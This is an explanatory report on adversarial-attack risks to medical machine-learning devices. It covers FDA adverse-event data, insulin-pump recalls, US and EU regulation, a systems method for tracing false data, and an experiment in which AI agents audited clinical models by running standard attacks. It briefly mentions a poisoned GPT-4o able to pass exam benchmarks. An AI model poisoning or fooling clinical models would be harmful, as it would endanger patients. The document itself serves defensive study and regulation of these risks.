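The FDA's adverse event database contains reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths from manufacturers, hospitals and patients. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. The most common problem was a poor-quality image (421 reports), followed by false negative results (103) and high readings (73). For 295 reports, no information about the problem was available.

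Some of these events had effects like those of an attack, though none required an attacker. In 2019 a heart monitor missed an abnormal rhythm because of a Bluetooth fault, and in 2024 an algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. The Dario glucose app was recalled, affecting 126,271 units, after it was found to be able to log one glucose reading twice.

An actual attack could look the same in the database. A nurse who reports a falsely high glucose reading usually can't tell whether the sensor was bad or someone altered the data, and Mitra and colleagues did not investigate the cause of each event. The database would also miss most attacks on an insurer's model, because no medical device would have malfunctioned. The records contain no confirmed adversarial attack, but that is weak evidence that none has happened.

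### Security flaws, ransomware and fraud

Security flaws in medical devices are much better documented. Mitra and colleagues describe an FDA recall, in the most serious class, over a possible weakness in the remote controllers for some insulin pumps. It affected more than 90,000 users. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps because a stranger nearby might have been able to connect to one wirelessly and change how much insulin it delivered. Both recalls concern weaknesses that someone could have exploited, and neither is evidence that anyone did.

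Ransomware has disrupted care. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites WannaCry, which affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Staff notice ransomware quickly because it locks their files. An adversarial attack can be harder to notice because the system keeps running but gives a different answer.

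Billing fraud is also well documented, but a false code on a claim is an adversarial attack only if someone chose it to mislead a model. These incidents are evidence of older and simpler crimes, and counting them all as adversarial attacks would make attacks on clinical models look common.

### Cheaper ways to do the same harm

Those simpler crimes are the main reason to doubt that anyone will bother with adversarial attacks. Someone who could connect to a recalled pump could change the insulin dose directly. Misleading a glucose model would take more work, because the attacker would have to send believable false readings, push the forecast high enough and rely on the patient or pump to act on it. A criminal who wants money from a hospital can lock its files, and an employee with access to a patient's record may be able to change a drug order.

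This argument is convincing for an attacker who already controls the device that delivers the treatment. It is weaker when an attacker can reach the model's input more easily than its output. A manufacturer might protect a pump's commands well but accept readings from another company's sensor. Of the seven automated insulin systems that Mitra and colleagues list, five include parts the FDA has designated as able to work with other manufacturers' products. The systems on the market when they wrote did not use machine learning, but they already turned sensor readings into insulin doses without a doctor checking each one.

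Connecting more medical devices also gives attackers more places to start. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of more than 966 medical products that found 993 vulnerabilities, most of them in health software applications. Methods of exploiting 160 of these were publicly available. They also cite an FBI notice reporting that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. These figures don't show how many of the vulnerabilities would let an attacker alter a model's input rather than, for example, only crash a program.

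Automation probably changes the incentives most in insurance. If a model approves or refuses claims without human review, an attacker who fools it gets paid, and the attack may look like an ordinary mistake. But submitting a false billing code is easier than fooling the model, unless the insurer demands images as proof.

Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle to attackers. In the audit experiment described below, AI agents wrote and ran standard attacks, at an average cost of less than a dollar per attempt for each of the two best agents. However, the agents had access to the model and the patient data, which an outsider would first have to obtain or imitate.

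Attackers have easier methods available, which is a good explanation for the lack of confirmed cases so far. Models still need testing, because hospitals may keep a model for many years while the systems around it become more automated. Finlayson and colleagues raised the same difficulty about acting early or late.

### What US law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. Manufacturers must plan how to handle vulnerabilities found after a device goes on sale and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of its security. They must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components so that people can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device.

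A separate quality regulation covers how companies design and test their devices. Since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to check that a finished design meets the requirements they set for it. A company that includes resistance to altered inputs among those requirements must verify that resistance. But neither Section 524B nor the quality regulation prescribes an adversarial test of a machine-learning model, so a company could omit the requirement.

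The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, recommends that manufacturers analyse the whole system around a device, including hospital networks, cloud services and other companies' software. Manufacturers should explain how the system would respond to an attack that could harm several patients at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward. They should also provide evidence from security tests, including tests of whether each protection works and a search for vulnerabilities.

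In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and a company can use another approach that satisfies the law. But the FDA considers that a device without adequate security controls has no reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so a company that doesn't follow the recommendations needs other evidence that its controls are adequate.

Most of these controls protect the route to the model. Authentication, for example, can stop an unknown device from sending glucose readings, but it can't stop an approved sensor from sending false readings after someone has tampered with it. A device could do well on tests of its passwords, encryption and updates even if a tiny change to an input changed its model's output.

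### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the guidance lists seven AI risks that manufacturers of cyber devices should address: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift.

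Most of the experiments described earlier used altered inputs, which fall under model evasion. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* quotes a description of poisoning that includes deliberately adding fake or maliciously modified data. The list is a useful start, but it does not specify how strong a test attack should be or how much accuracy a model may lose. Two manufacturers could both report testing for evasion even if one used a single FGSM step and the other used PGD with an attacker who knew about the defence.

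The document is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the FDA had moved the final version from its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 to its top list for fiscal 2027. The agency aims to finish it by the end of that fiscal year, in September 2027. Even the final recommendations would not be binding.

FDA reviewers may already expect more than the documents strictly require. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a dramatic increase in questions specific to machine learning, including some about data poisoning. Some questions concerned products with only a USB port and no internet connection. The law firm sees these questions first-hand because it advises companies on such applications, but it gives no count. It also points to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised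 technical report on security for machine-learning devices. A manufacturer may therefore need to show some evidence about poisoning or altered inputs to pass review, even though no US rule sets a standard test.

The rules are less settled for devices that use language models. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA suggests giving devices more scrutiny the more clinically important they are and the more independently they act. It also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

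The discussion paper sets no requirements. If the FDA adopts this approach and its benchmarks consist mainly of exam questions, a model like the poisoned GPT-4o described earlier could pass.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further by addressing both kinds of attack in law. Article 15 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale.

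These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU has postponed their start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The postponement is final, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

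The same law could also narrow what Article 15 means for medical devices. It lets the EU limit particular AI Act requirements where a product's existing rules already give equivalent protection, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU regulation on medical devices already requires manufacturers to consider information security, but it does not name adversarial examples. How much Article 15 adds could depend on whether that requirement counts as equivalent.

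Article 15 requires protection but does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. Manufacturers will have to document how they tested robustness, and technical standards may later specify these details. The table compares the main rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | Altered inputs and poisoned data | Adversarial robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 524B and quality regulation | Binding | Not named | No specific test required |
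| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Final, but not binding | Covered through general security controls | Security testing recommended |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Both named | Would be recommended, not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Both named | Evidence of robustness required, but no set test |

### Tracing false data through a whole system

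Two recent proposals try to make security assessments more thorough. Mitra and colleagues start with the connections between devices, because a secure model can still receive false data from an insecure sensor. They note that before 2014 no public summary of an authorised machine-learning device mentioned a security risk assessment. Such assessments have since become more common, but the group thinks the usual methods focus too much on individual components.

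The approach builds on STAMP, a theory that treats accidents as failures of control. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, if nothing prevents a dangerous combination. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and list the constraints that keep a patient safe. For an insulin app, one constraint might be that it must never recommend more insulin than the patient needs. The analysts then look for ways the app could break that constraint, such as a false reading, an old reading that the app treats as new, or a missing limit on the dose.

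The group has built tools for three stages of this work. In the first, an analyst adapts a template diagram to the device and fills in questionnaires about the equipment that can connect to it. The questions cover how people enter and check data, how the equipment communicates, which software it depends on and whether electromagnetic interference could affect it.

The second stage searches public databases for known weaknesses, recalls and adverse events involving that equipment. A program called MedAIScout also looks for published attacks on the kind of model the device uses. If the manufacturer has not disclosed the model, the program infers it from similar products. In a trial on five authorised devices, it found relevant attacks for four.

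In the third stage, a language model combines this information into scenarios of how false data could reach the clinical model and affect the patient. In the group's example, altered glucose readings lead an insulin app to recommend too much insulin. The analyst can then look for the best place to interrupt that sequence. A firm dose limit, for instance, might protect the patient whether the false reading came from an attacker or a faulty sensor.

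The method's main strength is that it covers accidents as well as attacks. The duplicated glucose reading in the Dario app and the Bluetooth fault in the heart monitor would both fit in such a diagram. Members of the group earlier analysed over 10,000 reports about surgical robots this way, looking for causes that recurred over 14 years.

The accuracy of the automated parts is less clear. The language model writes scenarios without accounting for existing protections, so an analyst has to discard the ones that would not work. Mitra and colleagues do not report what share of the scenarios were realistic or compare them with an expert list. Independent analysts also often have to infer which algorithm a device uses, and the group's 2024 survey and 2025 paper list different algorithms for some diabetes products. Manufacturers would get more reliable results because they know their own designs.

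The analysis also does not measure how a model responds to false data, which requires attacking the model itself. It might show that someone could alter a glucose reading, but not whether the forecast would change after a shift of 5 mg/dL or only after one of 100 mg/dL.

### AI agents as security auditors

Many hospitals have no one who can run such a test. In the 2026 paper discussed earlier, Eniolade examined whether AI agents could do it. The agents received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions with an outline of each attack. They had to write the code, run it and submit a report, using at most 40 commands.

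Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each audited the same six models three times, making 54 runs in all. Three of the models classified breast tumours and three predicted death in intensive care.

| Agent | Runs completed correctly | Average commands per run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

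In five of its seven failures, GPT-4o stopped before writing the report. In the other two, it submitted an empty file and made an arithmetic error, giving a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. The GPT-4o version tested dates from 2024, so its failures are a poor guide to what current agents would do.

In the successful runs, agents followed detailed instructions quickly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited all six models in about 25 minutes. But the instructions already specified the attacks and their settings, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could find a weakness that they did not cover. Eniolade also used only fairly simple models (logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost), not the neural networks that read images or heart tracings.

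A larger concern is what the agents were calculating. Eniolade devised the Security Posture Score, which combines four results, each between 0 and 1:

score = 100 × (0.35·F + 0.25·M + 0.20·C + 0.20·B)

F measures how well the model withstands an attack based on FGSM. M measures privacy by how hard it is to tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. C measures how closely predicted risks match real outcomes, and B is based on how many steps it takes to move a patient's data across the decision boundary. Eniolade rates models that score 80 or more as ready for use, those from 65 up to 80 as conditionally acceptable, and those below 65 as not recommended.

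Good results on the other measures can hide a serious vulnerability to attack. A model with an F of 0 and perfect results elsewhere would score 65 and receive a conditional rating. The intensive-care models have a milder version of this problem.

| Intensive-care model | Fall in AUROC under attack | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.233 | 55.60 | Not recommended |
| Random forest, recalibrated | 0.676 | 59.60 | Not recommended |
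| XGBoost, adversarially trained | 0 | 77.71 | Conditional |

The attack did almost three times as much damage to the random forest as to logistic regression, yet the random forest scored higher, mainly because its predicted risks were more accurate. XGBoost's top score is also doubtful, since the attack may have been poorly suited to that model. An agent can calculate all these numbers correctly without revealing either problem, because it is graded on matching Eniolade's reference answers.

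Eniolade consulted clinical, regulatory and security specialists about the weights, but no other group has validated the scheme. A hospital would learn more from separate results for each kind of attack, with limits based on the normal error of each measurement. Researchers could test the auditing agents by giving them models with known weaknesses, withholding the list of attacks and counting how many weaknesses the agents find.
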